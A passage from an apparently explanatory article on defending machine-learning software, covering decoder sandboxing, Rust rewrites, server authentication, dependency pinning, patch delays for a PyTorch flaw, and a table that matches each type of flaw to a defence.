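An attacker who takes over the loading process can still read other users' pictures in that process or pass a false picture to the model. Developers also have to describe their own data structures to FreePart by hand. FreePart is a research prototype, but GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux, isolates image decoders in everyday use. According to GNOME, its glycin library normally runs each decoder in a separate process with read-only access to the necessary files, no direct network access, a memory limit and a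 list of permitted system calls.

### Memory-safe languages

Writing a decoder in a memory-safe language such as Rust prevents most memory errors. The compiler rejects many unsafe uses of memory, and the compiled program stops before accessing an array out of bounds. Programmers can switch off some of these guarantees in sections marked "unsafe", but Dahlgren and colleagues found no such sections in the main safetensors library.

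GNOME's *glycin 3.1.0* lists Rust decoders for formats including BMP, GIF and JPEG 2000, while AVIF and HEIF still depend on a C++ library. According to *Rust PNG crate gets even faster, used by GNOME and Chromium*, GNOME's older image library became a thin wrapper around glycin on Linux in September 2025, and memory safety was a primary reason. *Remove kRustyPngFeature* removed the option to use the older PNG decoder in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based.

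Rust rewrites of image decoders do not protect a Python service that decodes images with Pillow or OpenCV. Rust also would not have prevented the infinite loops in NumPy and Pillow, because a loop can run forever without an invalid memory access. Rewriting a framework's operators would be far more work than rewriting a decoder, because they involve much more C++ and GPU code.

### Protecting servers

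Making a server listen only on localhost has no drawback when all the programs run on one machine, and it would have kept outsiders away from LMCache's faulty port. However, it did not protect Ray from a web page open in a browser on the same laptop. It also can't be used when several machines have to share the work.

A firewall or private network can protect such a cluster, but not from a trusted program that passes on an outsider's request, as MLflow did. Blocking outgoing requests to the cloud's metadata service would have protected the credentials there. Operators may overlook this measure because they often restrict only incoming connections.

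Authentication is the most important protection for Ray, because Ray is designed to run its users' code. But a secret token fails if operators leave it at a published example value, as some did with LiteLLM, or if someone intercepts it on an unencrypted connection.

Replacing pickle with a plain data format removes the cause of the LMCache and ShadowMQ flaws, so it works even if an attacker gets past the firewall. It does not prevent memory errors such as the one in llama.cpp, or stop an ordinary request from crashing vLLM. The best defence for a server that exchanges only data is therefore a plain format and a login, with the firewall as additional protection.

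### Dependencies and delayed updates

Version pinning means specifying the exact version of each package to install. Pip can also check each downloaded file against a hash, a short value calculated from the file's contents. The fake torchtriton package would have failed this check, although few people pin nightly builds, which change every day. A project pinned to an earlier version of Ultralytics would not have installed the crypto miner.

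Pinning also preserves old flaws until someone changes the version. Leaving versions open has a different risk, because pip may install an old release to satisfy another package's requirements. Dahlgren and colleagues found that most of safetensors' Python dependencies had no version limit. One was PaddlePaddle, and at the time every version except the latest had a critical code-execution flaw.

An inventory of components shows which applications need an update. Tools such as pip-audit compare the installed Python packages with lists of known flaws. They may miss a library copied inside another package, such as the copy of OpenJPEG in Pillow, and they cannot report a flaw that nobody has catalogued. Publication in a vulnerability database can take up to 392 days, according to earlier research that Nguyen and colleagues cite.

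Many flaws can be fully fixed only by updating promptly, but installing every release immediately is also risky. Waiting a few days might have spared many users the malicious versions of Ultralytics, but the same delay would have left MLflow users exposed to attacks that began within hours. A sensible compromise is to install security fixes immediately and delay other updates.

Even a published fix may take a long time to reach users. PyTorch's developers fixed the memory errors in weights_only (CVE-2026-24747) in January 2026. On 19 November, almost ten months later, Debian's security tracker still listed the PyTorch packages in Debian's stable release and the one before it as vulnerable. Only the testing and unstable branches had the fix. Debian classed the flaw as a "minor issue" and planned no separate security announcement for those two releases, although its severity score is 8.8. At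 the end of May, Ubuntu's record still marked both listed releases that include PyTorch as "needs evaluation".

This delay affects only people who install PyTorch from their Linux distribution. Those who use pip could upgrade as soon as PyTorch published version 2.10.0. In Debian's older release, the flaw adds little danger to an ordinary call to torch.load, because that version of PyTorch leaves weights_only off by default. The stable release has the setting on by default, so its users are more likely to rely on this flawed protection.

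### Matching defences to flaws

The defences below would have prevented the attacks described or limited their damage. Updating also works against any flaw, but only once someone has found and fixed it.

| Type of flaw | Cases | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Memory error in a decoder | OpenCV's BMP reader, Pillow's FlashPix reader | A decoder in a memory-safe language, or a separate low-privilege process; a list of permitted formats for FlashPix |
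| Endless loop or excessive memory use | Pillow's EPS and PNG readers | A separate decoding process with time and memory limits |
| Unchecked operator arguments | SparseFillEmptyRows, UnsortedSegmentSum | Checks in the operator, or in the application if users supply tensors |
| Code in a pickle model file | Malicious models on Hugging Face | Safetensors, or weights_only in a fixed version |
| Memory error in a restricted loader | CVE-2026-24747 | Safetensors |
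| Configuration that leads to code | Keras safe mode, Transformers | Loading in a sandbox without network access or personal files |
| Misuse of legitimate operators | TensorAbuse | The same sandbox during inference, or dynamic analysis beforehand |
| Code in network messages | LMCache, ShadowMQ | A data format without function calls, and authentication |
| Jobs accepted without a login | Ray | Secret tokens |
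| Requests passed on to internal systems | MLflow | Authentication, and a block on access to the metadata service |
| Malicious package | torchtriton, Ultralytics | Pinned versions with hashes |
| Wrong result after compilation | PairwiseDistance | Comparing compiled and eager results before deployment |
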